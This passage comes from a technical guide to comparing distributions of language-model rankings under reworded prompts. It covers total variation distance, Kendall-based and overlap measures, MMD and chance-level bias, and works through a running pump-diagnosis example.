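Each item's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all runs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the twenty original pump answers, A's ranks add up to 24, B's to 40 and C's to 56. The average is 40, so S = 16² + 0² + 16² = 512, and W = (12 × 512) / (400 × 24) = 0.64.

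Fröhling and colleagues found mean W values of only 0.25 to 0.5, after correcting for tied scores. With 100 runs, W is close to the average rank correlation between two runs, so on average two rankings agreed only weakly or moderately. Some of this disagreement may come from ranking the questions by their scores. The surveys had between 207 and 582 questions, so a change of a few points in one score could move a question past many others. A model that ranks three causes in one answer might be much more consistent.

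Agreement was highest for the survey with the fewest questions. Fröhling and colleagues suggest this may be because it allowed fewer possible rankings. That explanation seems doubtful because W already adjusts for the number of items. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m for m runs, or 0.01 for 100 runs, regardless of the number of items.

W also can't show whether an edit changed the rankings, because it measures agreement within a single batch. A batch of twenty ABC rankings and a batch of twenty CBA rankings would each have a W of 1.

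Bagga and colleagues tested whether their product results depended on the seed. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview rank ten products for each of 200 shopping queries, using three seeds. They also ran a similar test at different temperatures with Claude and Gemini. Each time, they measured how many places a product gained or lost when its description was rewritten. The average gain never shifted by more than 0.17 places between runs. Results for individual queries were less stable, with correlations between runs of 0.66 to 0.92. A stable average over 200 queries doesn't mean that the ranking for any one query is stable, because random changes in different queries partly cancel out.

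They also dropped any query for which a ranking failed to parse in any of the compared runs, which left 190 to 197 of the 200. The differences between runs were small enough that even these few missing queries could matter. If ten missing queries had gained five places more than the rest, including them would have raised the average by 0.25 places, more than any shift between runs. Such a large difference is unlikely, but an evaluator can rule it out only by saving and reading the failed answers.

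## What total variation distance registers and what it misses

The two pump reports gave a TV of 0.20. Suppose again that the observed shares are the true probabilities. For the original report, the model then returns ABC with probability 0.6 and ACB and BAC with probability 0.2 each. For the reworded report, it returns ABC with probability 0.4, ACB with 0.3, BAC with 0.2 and BCA with 0.1.

### The largest change in any event

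An *event* is any yes-or-no statement about the ranking, such as "A is first" or "B is above C". A true TV of 0.20 means that no event's probability changes by more than 0.20 and at least one changes by exactly that much. In the pump example, one such event is "the ranking is ABC", which falls from 0.6 to 0.4. "A is first" and "B is above C" each fall only from 0.8 to 0.7.

This follows because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the total lost by some rankings equals the total gained by others. Here ABC loses 0.20, while ACB and BCA gain 0.10 each. The event that changes most contains every ranking that lost probability and none that gained any. Its change is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the definition of TV.

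The limit also covers events that the engineer never thought to check. It extends to averages too: if a quantity depends only on the ranking, rewording can change its average by at most the TV times the gap between its highest and lowest possible values. Suppose the bearing (A) is to blame, and a fitter works down the list, spending an hour on each cause. Finding the fault takes between one and three hours, so the rewording can change the average time by at most 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. The average actually rises by 12 minutes, from 1.2 to 1.4 hours.

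### Pairing the runs

A *coupling* pairs each run on one report with a run on the other, while each report keeps its own ranking distribution. TV is also the lowest rate of disagreement between paired rankings that any coupling can achieve, a standard result that Levin illustrates with coin tosses in *Coupling*. A TV of 0.20 therefore means that the pump runs can be paired so that their rankings differ only 20% of the time.

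One way to build the pairs is as follows:

1. Draw a ranking for the original report.
2. If it is ACB or BAC, use the same ranking for the reworded report, which gives both at least as often.
3. If it is ABC, keep it with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Otherwise replace it with ACB or BCA, choosing between them with equal chance.

The second ranking in each pair then has exactly the reworded report's probabilities, and the two rankings differ with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) describes the general procedure. The procedure is used in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text quickly and a larger one accepts or replaces each token.

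Sharing a seed also pairs runs, but it doesn't always minimize how often their rankings differ. In the earlier seed example, the two reports got different rankings for 40% of seeds, twice the minimum. Levin's example shows that sharing one random number does reach the minimum when there are only two outcomes, such as "A is first" and "A is not first".

### Disagreement between independent runs

The engineer's actual runs are independent, so they disagree much more often than runs matched by the best pairing. For two outcomes, Levin gives the disagreement rate for independent runs as p + q − 2pq, where p and q are the probabilities of the same outcome under the two prompts. If A ranks first in 80% of original runs and 70% of reworded ones, two independent runs, one from each prompt, disagree about whether A is first 38% of the time, compared with 10% under the best pairing.

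Independent runs can disagree often even when TV is 0. If a model chose uniformly at random among the six pump rankings under every wording, TV would be 0, but two runs would differ 83% of the time.

Subtracting the disagreement rate for reruns of one prompt doesn't reliably fix this. Single runs of the two pump reports give different rankings 66% of the time, but two runs of the reworded report differ 70% of the time. An engineer who used the reworded report as the benchmark would conclude that changing the wording made the rankings more alike. The rate between prompts is never lower than the average of the two rerun rates, which is 63% here, but the excess of 3 percentage points is hard to interpret. The excess equals half the sum of the squared differences between the rankings' probabilities under the two prompts, so many small changes add little to it.

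The independent disagreement rate is still worth reporting because it shows how often a second request would give users a different ranking. TV is a better measure of the edit's effect.

### Changes that leave the most common answer alone

Many studies count how often an edit changes a model's answer, which they call the *flip rate*. A flip rate based only on the most likely answer can miss a real change, for the same reason that a test at temperature zero can. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate is 0, but TV is 0.10. The flip rate would also be 0 for the pump reports, because ABC is the most common ranking for both.

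Priest found many such hidden changes in the consumer complaints he studied. One of his systems, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy tier instead of a single answer. Its most likely tier was the same across all 36 rewrites for 63% of complaints when one model wrote the rewrites and 74% when another did. But in about a quarter of those complaints, the probability of a monetary remedy varied by more than 0.10.

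A change in a model's probabilities can matter to someone acting on its answer even if the most likely answer stays the same. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) compares the probabilities (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Both favour the first option, but someone given the first set might reasonably ask for more evidence before doing anything expensive. The total variation distance between the two sets is 0.47.

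### Why researchers choose TV

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used total variation distance to compare people's survey answers with those of language models imitating them. They note that it works for any set of separate outcomes, gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, and always lies between 0 and 1. These properties also make it suitable for rankings.

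Wagner, Feder and Abend (2024), in *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS*, chose TV for a more mathematical reason. They were comparing models' predictions of which way a lever would tip with the true probabilities, and TV makes it simple to derive limits on how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. The Jensen-Shannon distance gave similar results in their experiments, which suggests that the choice of measure isn't always critical, though their lever had only two outcomes and a ranking has many more.

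The main alternative in machine learning is *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(r) × ln(P(r)/Q(r)).

As Yang and colleagues point out, KL depends on which distribution comes first and has no upper limit. With the original pump report first, KL is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.16. With the reworded report first, it is infinite, because BCA has probability 0.1 under the reworded report and 0 under the original. A single new ranking in twenty runs would also make a KL computed from raw counts infinite.

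*Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

For the pump, √(0.162/2) = 0.28, which is above the TV of 0.20. The inequality is useful when a study reports only KL. For example, a KL of 0.02 guarantees that no event changed in probability by more than 0.10. This form requires natural logarithms, so a KL in base 2 must first be multiplied by 0.69. The bound is uninformative once KL reaches 2, because TV can't exceed 1. A tiny TV doesn't limit KL, which can still be infinite.

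### A single swap can score as high as a full reversal

TV's main weakness for rankings is that it ignores how different two rankings are. Suppose one prompt always gives ABCDE and another always gives ABCED. The distributions have no ranking in common, so TV is 1, although only the last two items are swapped. TV would also be 1 if the second prompt always gave the reverse order, EDCBA.

Kendall distance separates these cases. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) describes it as the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other. It ranges from 0 to n(n − 1)/2 for n items, so with five items the single swap scores 1 and the reversal scores 10.

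TV has this weakness because it counts every mismatch equally. Williams and colleagues explain that TV is a special case of *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For TV, the distance between any two different outcomes is 1. They used TV for survey questions whose answers have no order, but for scales such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" they used a version in which the distance is greater between answers further apart on the scale. Evaluators can do the same for rankings by making the distance between two rankings depend on how far the items move, as *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) does with Kendall distance.

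TV also doesn't measure whether a change made the ranking better or worse. If the bearing had failed, the pump rewording made the assistant less accurate, because A came first less often. If the two reports were swapped, the rewording would make the assistant more accurate, but TV would still be 0.20.

### Grouping rankings

An evaluator can make TV more relevant by grouping rankings before comparing them. This is called *coarsening*. For example, ABC and ACB belong together if only the first item matters. The pump reports then compare as follows:

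| What is compared | Original report | Reworded report | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | ABC 0.6, ACB 0.2, BAC 0.2 | ABC 0.4, ACB 0.3, BAC 0.2, BCA 0.1 | 0.20 |
| First item | A 0.8, B 0.2 | A 0.7, B 0.3 | 0.10 |
| First two items, in either order | A and B 0.8, A and C 0.2 | A and B 0.6, A and C 0.3, B and C 0.1 | 0.20 |
| A against C | A higher 1.0 | A higher 0.9, C higher 0.1 | 0.10 |

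The first-item distance is smaller because changes among rankings with the same first item can cancel. The probability of ABC falls by 0.20 and that of ACB rises by 0.10, so the probability that A is first falls by only 0.10.

Grouping rankings can never increase TV. TV is the largest change in the probability of any event, and every event about the groups, such as "A is first", is also an event about the full rankings. If the TV between two distributions of full rankings is 0.05, then the TV for the first item, the top three or the order of any pair is at most 0.05.

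A small distance after grouping doesn't guarantee a small distance between the full rankings. If one prompt always gives ABCDE and another always gives ABCED, the TV is 0 for the first item, the top three and nine of the ten pairs, but 1 for the full rankings. Checking every pair can also miss a change. Suppose one prompt gives ABC half the time and CBA half the time, while another gives ACB half the time and BCA half the time. Each item beats each other item exactly half the time under both prompts, so every pair has a TV of 0, but the full-ranking TV is 1. Comparing the first items would detect this change, with a TV of 0.50, because A comes first half the time under both prompts, while C comes first the rest of the time under the first prompt and B does under the second.

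### Choosing what to compare

Full rankings soon become too numerous to compare with a modest number of runs:

| Items in the case | Full rankings | Possible top threes, ignoring order | Possible first items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 120 | 10 |

If a model spreads its answers widely over the rankings of ten items, two batches of twenty runs may share no ranking even when the prompt is the same. The plug-in estimate would then be 1. Small batches tend to push the estimate upward. The same forty runs could still give a useful estimate for which item ranks first, or for the order of one pair, which has only two outcomes.

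The evaluator should first ask how the ranking will be used, rather than let the number of runs alone settle the choice. If a fitter checks only the top cause before calling a specialist, the first item matters. If the van carries parts for two causes, the evaluator should compare the top two as a set, because the same parts go in the van in either order. If a plant shuts down whenever the assistant ranks a bearing fault above a motor fault, the order of those two faults matters. If the fitter works through the whole list, the full ranking matters, but TV alone is a poor summary because it doesn't reflect that a swap at the top wastes more time than one at the bottom.

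The engineer has to choose what to compare, as well as the margin, before seeing the counts. The pump edit scores 0.10 or 0.20 depending on what is compared, so an engineer with a margin of 0.15 who chose afterwards could get either verdict. If two teams use the ranking differently, the report can give a distance for each team.

Priest's results show how much these levels can differ. He had Jev score pairs of texts and computed the TV over the three tiers. The average TV was 0.021 for the same text scored twice, 0.058 when the answer options appeared in reverse order, and about 0.09 for two paraphrases. But when he turned Jev's probabilities into decisions by paying every complaint above a cut-off, two rewrites received different monetary decisions only 2.6% to 3.3% of the time, because most changes in probability didn't move a complaint across the cut-off. The comparison is loose because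 the paraphrases in the TV figure came from two different models, while each decision figure compares rewrites from a single model.

He also reports an *expected tier*, which is the probability of a non-monetary remedy plus twice the probability of a monetary one. Moving 0.10 of probability from no action to a monetary remedy raises the expected tier by 0.20, and moving it to a non-monetary remedy raises the tier by 0.10, but TV is 0.10 in both cases.

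### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-text answers need to be grouped by meaning before they are compared. In one of Dixon's examples, a model describes a patient as needing "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After the input is reworded, these probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40, while "routine follow-up" stays at 0.40. The TV between the two distributions over phrases is 0.25. If the first two phrases mean the same thing, "urgent" has probability 0.60 both times, and the TV between the distributions over meanings is 0.

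Dixon also proves a limit on how much a rewording can change the grouped probabilities when the evaluator discards answers that fit no group and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

TV after grouping and rescaling ≤ 2 × TV before / m,

where m is a minimum share of answers that fit a group under both prompts. The ordinary rule that grouping can't increase TV is standard, as Dixon says. His theorem adds the effect of discarding answers, which can increase it.

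He illustrates the limit with a model that calls a case urgent, routine or unsure with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A paraphrase changes these to 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05, a TV of 0.01. A negation changes them to 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, a TV of 0.65. Every answer fits a group, so m is 1, and the theorem limits the change to 0.02 for the paraphrase and 1.30 for the negation. The second limit has no effect, because the change cannot exceed 1. Both limits are looser than necessary, because the ordinary rule gives 0.01 and 0.65 when no answers are discarded.

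The negation changed the facts, so its TV of 0.65 isn't a fault. Dixon's measurements on two small GPT models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. An irrelevant administrative sentence moved the answer probabilities by an average TV of 0.047 in one model and 0.072 in the other, while contradictory evidence moved them by 0.174 and 0.258. He used only 12 scenarios per model, so these averages are imprecise.

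Dropping failed answers can hide a difference or create a false one, as in the earlier pump examples. It can also make a real difference look larger. Suppose the assistant refuses to rank the causes in 16 of 20 runs for each report. The four remaining original runs all give ABC, while the four reworded runs give ABC twice and ACB twice. If refusals count as an outcome, two of the twenty answers differ and the TV is 0.10. If the engineer drops them, two of the four remaining answers differ and the TV is 0.50. An evaluator who reports the larger figure, which rests on only eight runs, should also report the refusal rate.

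## Other ways to compare rankings and when to use them

Total variation distance treats a swap at the bottom of a list the same as a complete reversal, so an evaluator who cares how far items move needs another measure. The alternatives are easy to mix up because some compare two single rankings and others compare two distributions of rankings. Kendall distance, for example, compares one ranking with another, such as ABC with BCA, but the engineer has twenty runs of each pump report and needs one number for how much the two batches differ.

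### Comparing two single rankings

Kendall distance is the number of item pairs that two rankings place in opposite order. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other. ABC and BCA order A and B differently, and also A and C, but both put B above C, so their distance is 2. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance by the total number of pairs to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 2/3 here.

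*Kendall's tau*, used earlier to compare leaderboards, puts the same information on a scale from 1 to −1. With K for the Kendall distance and n for the number of items, Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking*, give the formula as

tau = 1 − 4K / (n(n − 1)).

For ABC and BCA, tau is 1 − 8/6 = −0.33.

*Spearman's footrule* adds up the number of places each item moves. Going from ABC to BCA, A falls two places while B and C rise one place each, so the footrule is 4. *Spearman's rho* squares the moves before adding them:

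rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places an item moves. The squares here are 4, 1 and 1, so rho is 1 − 36/24 = −0.50.

Spearman's rho squares each item's change in rank, so one long move counts for more than several short moves that add up to the same distance. For example, BADCE and BCADE both have a Kendall distance of 2 and a footrule distance of 4 from ABCDE. But rho is 0.8 for BADCE, where two neighbouring pairs swap, and 0.7 for BCADE, where A drops two places.

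The table compares ABC with every possible ranking of the pump's causes:

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Tau | Footrule | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ACB or BAC | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| BCA or CAB | 2 | −0.33 | 4 | −0.50 |
| CBA | 3 | −1 | 4 | −1 |

The footrule F can never be far from the Kendall distance. Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that

K ≤ F ≤ 2K,

a result that *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* uses to move between the two measures. There is usually little reason to report both, since a small value of one guarantees a fairly small value of the other.

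The footrule (F) and the number of reversed pairs (K) can differ on which of two changes is larger. If the original order is ABC, BCA reverses two pairs and CBA reverses all three, but both have a footrule of 4 because B stays in second place in CBA. *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group* gives a sharper version of the inequality between them, K + E ≤ F ≤ 2K, where E is the smallest number of swaps, between any two items, that restores the original order. Swapping A and C turns CBA back into ABC, so E is 1 and the footrule must be at least 3 + 1 = 4. The footrule equals 2K only when no three items appear in reverse order. CBA reverses all three of its items, so its footrule is less than 6.

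### Long lists and lists with different items

Neither Kendall distance nor the footrule depends on where in the list a change happens. Swapping the first two of ten causes gives a Kendall distance of 1 and a footrule of 2, and so does swapping the last two. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, argue that this is wrong for search results, where moving a highly relevant document should increase the distance more than moving an irrelevant one, and a change near the top should increase it more than one near the bottom. They add weights for items and positions to both measures, and a version of the Diaconis-Graham relation still holds. An engineer could use item weights to make a misplaced motor fault count for more if replacing a motor is expensive.

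Search engines can return lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced *rank-biased overlap* (RBO) to compare such lists. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) points out that Kendall's and Spearman's measures can't do this because they need a position for every item in both lists.

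RBO starts from the *agreement* at each depth d, which is the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common. It then takes a weighted average over all depths:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × agreement(d),

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. A smaller p gives more weight to the top.

Swapping the first two items of ABCDE lowers the agreement from 1 to 0 at depth 1 and leaves it at 1 at every other depth, so RBO equals p. Swapping the last two lowers the agreement only at depth 4, from 1 to 3/4. The top swap scores 0.50 with p = 0.5 and 0.90 with p = 0.9, while the bottom swap scores 0.98 with either value. The choice of p can make the same change look large or small, so the evaluator should choose p in advance.

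A simpler option is *average overlap*, which *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) defines alongside RBO. It gives every depth the same weight, down to a fixed limit. Under this measure, the two swaps score 0.80 and 0.95. Average overlap still favours the top somewhat, because an item near the top affects the agreement at more depths.

RBO can also allow for items that the evaluator hasn't seen. Suppose an assistant recommends products A, B and C in one run and A, D and B in another, and the software cuts off both lists after three items. The agreements at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. With p = 0.5, the RBO of the full lists is between 0.76, if they share no further items, and 0.83, if they agree as much as possible. But if the full lists contain only three products, there are no unseen items, and the part of the score for greater depths depends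 on an arbitrary assumption.

Tied items need care as well. Corsi and Urbano looked at submissions to a yearly web-search evaluation from 2009 to 2014 and found ties in 77% of them. Some software breaks ties by document ID, which puts tied documents in the same order in both lists and makes the lists look too similar. Corsi and Urbano describe two better treatments that suit different meanings of a tie:

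- If the tie means that the order is unknown, the evaluator averages over every possible order. When "A and B equally, then C" is compared with ABC, the agreement at depth 1 is 1/2, because A comes first in half of the possible orders.
- If the tied items really share a rank, both count as being in first place. The evaluator divides twice the number of shared items by the combined size of the two top groups, which gives 2/3.

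*Jaccard similarity*, the measure of overlap that Amplifying used for ChatGPT's recommendations, ignores order. It divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either list, which gives 2/4 = 0.50 for the two product lists above. For complete pump rankings it is always 1, because they all contain the same three causes.

Jaccard similarity also depends on how long the lists are. If one answer recommends three products and another recommends the same three plus seven more, the similarity is 0.30. A rewording that just makes an assistant list more products could therefore look as if it had changed the assistant's preferences.

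### Why comparing summaries can hide a change

Two batches can be compared by summarising each with a single ranking and then comparing the summaries. A common choice of summary is the *Kemeny consensus*, the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the runs in the batch. Lanctot and colleagues use it to combine the results of many tests into one ranking of AI systems.

For the pump, the consensus is ABC for both reports, so the Kendall distance between the summaries is 0. Average ranks show little more, since A, B and C average 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 for the original report and 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 for the reworded one, which gives the same order.

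The rankings did become more spread out. The average Kendall distance from a run to the consensus rose from (4 + 4)/20 = 0.4 for the original report to (6 + 4 + 2 × 2)/20 = 0.7 for the reworded one. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* calls the consensus alone a very crude summary and uses this average distance to measure spread.

The Mallows model gives a more extreme example. As Kliachkin and colleagues explain, its parameter θ controls how quickly rankings become less likely as they get further from the central ranking, whichever ranking that is. A ranking at Kendall distance K from the centre has probability proportional to e^(−θK). With three items and ABC at the centre, the model gives ABC 76% of the time when θ is 2 and 32% of the time when θ is 0.5. The consensus is ABC in both cases, but the TV between the two distributions is 0.45, a difference a user would notice.

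Another shortcut is to average the Kendall distance over all pairs of runs with one run from each batch. For the pump this gives 0.86, which sounds informative until one compares runs of the same report. The average distance between two independent runs of one prompt is

2 × Σ q(1 − q),

where the sum covers every pair of items and q is the probability that the first item in the pair ranks above the second. This gives 0.64 for the original report and 1.02 for the reworded one. Rankings of different reports are therefore closer together on average than two rankings of the reworded report, for the same reason that raw disagreement rates were misleading earlier. A useful comparison has to use both whole distributions.

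### Jensen-Shannon divergence

*Jensen-Shannon divergence*, or JSD, is a version of Kullback-Leibler divergence that avoids infinite values. It first averages the two distributions to get a mixture M, then measures how far each one is from M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Every ranking that appears in P or Q also appears in M, so neither term can be infinite. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1.

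The mixture for the pump gives ABC a probability of 0.50, ACB 0.25, BAC 0.20 and BCA 0.05, and the JSD is 0.07. Some studies instead report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.27 here. Figures from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same measure.

JSD puts more weight than TV on rankings that appear or disappear when the input is reworded. In the pump example, the ranking BCA never occurred with the original report, and it accounts for 70% of the JSD but only a quarter of the TV. The extra weight may be useful if a new ranking would be alarming, but here that 70% comes from just two answers. Like TV, JSD ignores how different two rankings are, so a change from always ABCDE to always ABCED gets the maximum score of 1.

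### Wasserstein distance with Kendall distance as the cost

Wasserstein distance can measure how much reordering an edit caused if it uses Kendall distance to compare individual rankings. It is then the smallest average Kendall distance between a ranking from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt, taken over all couplings of the two prompts' ranking distributions.

For the pump reports:

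1. A probability of 0.10 moves from ABC to ACB, which reverses one pair and costs 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.
2. Another 0.10 moves from ABC to BCA, which reverses two pairs and costs 0.10 × 2 = 0.20.
3. Everything else stays where it is.

The total is 0.30 pair reversals per run. Dividing by the three pairs gives 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To be sure that no cheaper plan exists, the engineer can look at the pairs separately:

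| Pair | Original report | Reworded report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| A above C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| B above C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.10 |

If the probability that A is above B changes by 0.10, any plan has to reverse that pair in at least 10% of runs. The same is true for the other two pairs. Kendall distance counts reversals across all pairs, so the plan's average Kendall distance must be at least 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30. *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (Achab, Korba and Clémençon, 2018) proves this lower limit for any number of items. It also proves that the Wasserstein distance equals the limit when one of the two prompts gives the same ranking every time.

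The limit is useful for long lists because it requires much less data than the full distribution. Ten items, for example, have only 45 pairs. But the limit can be far too low. In the earlier example, one prompt's rankings are split evenly between ABC and CBA, and the other's between ACB and BCA. The limit is 0, but the true Wasserstein distance is 1 because matching the two distributions requires reversing one pair in every run.

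Unlike TV, Wasserstein distance distinguishes small reorderings from large ones, but it doesn't measure how many runs changed. The plan above for the pump changes 20% of runs, but another plan gives the same distance of 0.30 by reversing one pair in each of 30% of runs. TV gives the smallest possible share of changed runs, so it makes sense to report both.

Scaled Kendall distance can also make an important change look trivial. If an edit always swaps the top two of ten items, the distance is one reversal per run, or 1/45 ≈ 0.02 after scaling. An evaluator who cares mainly about the top ranks can use another distance, such as 1 − RBO.

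### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares how similar runs are within each batch with how similar they are between batches. It needs a *kernel*, a suitable function that scores the similarity of two rankings. In terms of averages,

MMD² = (similarity of two original runs) + (similarity of two reworded runs) − 2 × (similarity of one run from each).

The two runs in each comparison are independent. When estimating these averages from actual answers, the evaluator should leave out comparisons of a run with itself, because they would make each batch look more consistent than it is.

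*On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings* (Mania, Ramdas and colleagues, 2017) studies two kernels based on Kendall distance. The *Kendall kernel* is Kendall's tau. The *Mallows kernel* is e^(−νK), where K is the Kendall distance and the evaluator chooses ν. It equals 1 for identical rankings and falls towards 0 as more pairs disagree.

With the Kendall kernel, the average similarities for the pump are 0.573 within the original report, 0.320 within the reworded report and 0.427 between the two. MMD² is 0.573 + 0.320 − 2 × 0.427, or about 0.04, so MMD is 0.20, which equals the TV here only by coincidence.

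Mania and colleagues prove that MMD with the Kendall kernel depends only on pairwise probabilities. It equals

(2/√N) × √(Σ (change in pairwise probability)²),

where N is the number of pairs. If every pairwise probability stays the same, MMD is 0, even when the distributions are completely different. That happens with the example of ABC and CBA against ACB and BCA.

The Kendall kernel misses rapidly more of the distribution as the number of items grows. Describing a distribution over the six rankings of three items takes five numbers, since the sixth probability follows from the others, and the kernel captures three of those five dimensions. For five items, it captures 10 of 119, so the distribution can change in the other 109 without affecting the result.

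The Mallows kernel doesn't have this problem. Mania and colleagues prove that its MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. In the half-and-half example, the MMD is 0.74 with ν = 1. It detects the difference because it also depends on combinations of pairs, such as how often A ranks above B and B ranks above C in the same run.

The Kendall kernel may still be the better choice when there are few runs. Mania and colleagues compared the kernels on a 2001 European survey in which people ranked six sources of science news. They took random samples of 30 people aged 40 or younger and 30 older people, and calculated the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the two groups had the same preferences. It was 0.7% with the Kendall kernel and 47.7% with the Mallows kernel at ν = 1. With 50 people in each group, the difference was clear with both kernels, at 0.2% and 0.5%. Comparing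 men and women gave a similar pattern at larger sample sizes. The difference was clear with both kernels at 600 people per group, but not convincing with either at 300.

These figures come from individual random samples, so their exact sizes may not carry over to other data, but the general pattern makes sense. Age probably shifted many pairwise preferences, such as whether people rank the internet above newspapers, and the Kendall kernel detects only shifts of that kind. The Mallows kernel is also sensitive to more complicated changes, which adds noise when there aren't any.

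When the Mallows kernel's parameter ν is small, the kernel depends mainly on pairwise preferences, like the Kendall kernel. When ν is very large, the kernel counts only identical rankings as similar, so it no longer measures how far items moved.

### Choosing a measure

MMD is harder to explain to users than the other distances between distributions, because an MMD of 0.20 doesn't correspond to a share of runs or a number of reversals. It is probably most useful for detecting a change, while another measure describes how large the change is.

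For open-ended lists, counting how often each item appears is a good starting point. Jaccard similarity and RBO compare whole lists, but their averages between different prompts need to be checked against their averages between reruns of the same prompt.

| Purpose | Measure | Pump result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any change at all | TV between full rankings; with many possible rankings, MMD with the Mallows kernel | TV = 0.20 | TV ignores how far items move; MMD has no simple unit |
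| Find a change of winner | TV between first items | 0.10 | Any change below first place |
| Find a change in pairwise preferences | Change in each pair's probability, or MMD with the Kendall kernel | 0.10 for each pair; MMD = 0.20 | Changes that leave every pairwise probability the same |
| Measure the size of a reordering | Wasserstein distance with Kendall distance as the cost | 0.30 reversals per run | Whether the change is at the top or the bottom |
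| Compare the top of a long list | Wasserstein distance with 1 − RBO as the cost | Not needed for three items | Most changes lower down; the result depends on p |
| Compare open-ended lists | Share of runs naming each item; Jaccard similarity for whole sets; RBO if order matters | Not applicable | The first two ignore order; Jaccard similarity also falls when only the length changes |

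## Separating the effect of an edit from run-to-run variation

The TV distance of 0.20 between the pump reports comes from only twenty runs of each. To tell whether the rewording had any effect, the engineer needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce.

### How large a distance chance produces

The plug-in estimate of TV is biased upward. By chance, the second batch may contain more or fewer ABC rankings than the first, but TV uses absolute differences, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. If two prompts have the same ranking distribution, the true TV is 0, but the estimate is above 0 unless both batches contain exactly the same number of each ranking.

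A normal approximation gives the average TV between two batches of n runs from one distribution:

average TV ≈ Σ √(p(r) × (1 − p(r))) / √(πn),

where p(r) is the probability of ranking r.

If the pump edit had no effect, the best estimate of the shared distribution comes from pooling all forty runs, which gives ABC a probability of 0.50, ACB 0.25, BAC 0.20 and BCA 0.05. The corresponding values of √(p(1 − p)) are 0.500, 0.433, 0.400 and 0.218, which add up to 1.551. Dividing by √(20π) = 7.93 gives 0.20. The engineer should therefore expect a TV of about 0.20, the same as the observed value, even if the edit had no effect.

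Comparing only the first item doesn't separate the edit's effect from chance here. Item A came first in 30 of the 40 runs, so chance alone would produce a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.11 between the first-item distributions, and the observed value is 0.10.

The bias grows with the number of rankings the model uses. For S equally likely rankings, the formula becomes √((S − 1)/(πn)), so a model that chose evenly among all six pump rankings would show an average TV of 0.28 between two batches of twenty. Smoothing the observed frequencies before computing the distance doesn't solve this in general. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) studies the L₁ distance, which is twice the TV, and proves that no method of this kind achieves the best possible worst-case accuracy, even when one of the two distributions is known exactly.

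More runs do help. With 200 runs per batch, the chance value for the pump falls to about 0.06, so a TV of 0.20 would stand out clearly. A *chi-square* statistic shows the same thing. For two batches of equal size, it divides the squared difference in each ranking's counts by their sum, then adds the results:

16/20 + 4/10 + 0/8 + 4/2 = 3.2.

With four rankings, the statistic has three degrees of freedom and averages about 3 when the edit has no effect, so 3.2 is unremarkable. The same proportions in batches of 200 give 32, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

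### Agreement within and between prompts

The engineer can also see the problem by counting how often two runs give the same ranking. The twenty runs on the original report form 190 pairs, of which 78 (41%) agree. For the reworded report, 50 of 190 pairs (26%) agree. The average of these two rates is 34%. Pairing each original run with each reworded run gives 400 pairs, and 136 of these agree, which is also 34%.

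The rates within each report are slightly lower than the earlier 44% and 30% because no run is paired with itself here.

The 66% flip rate between the two reports is no higher than the average rate between two runs of the same report, so it is no evidence that the rewording had an effect.

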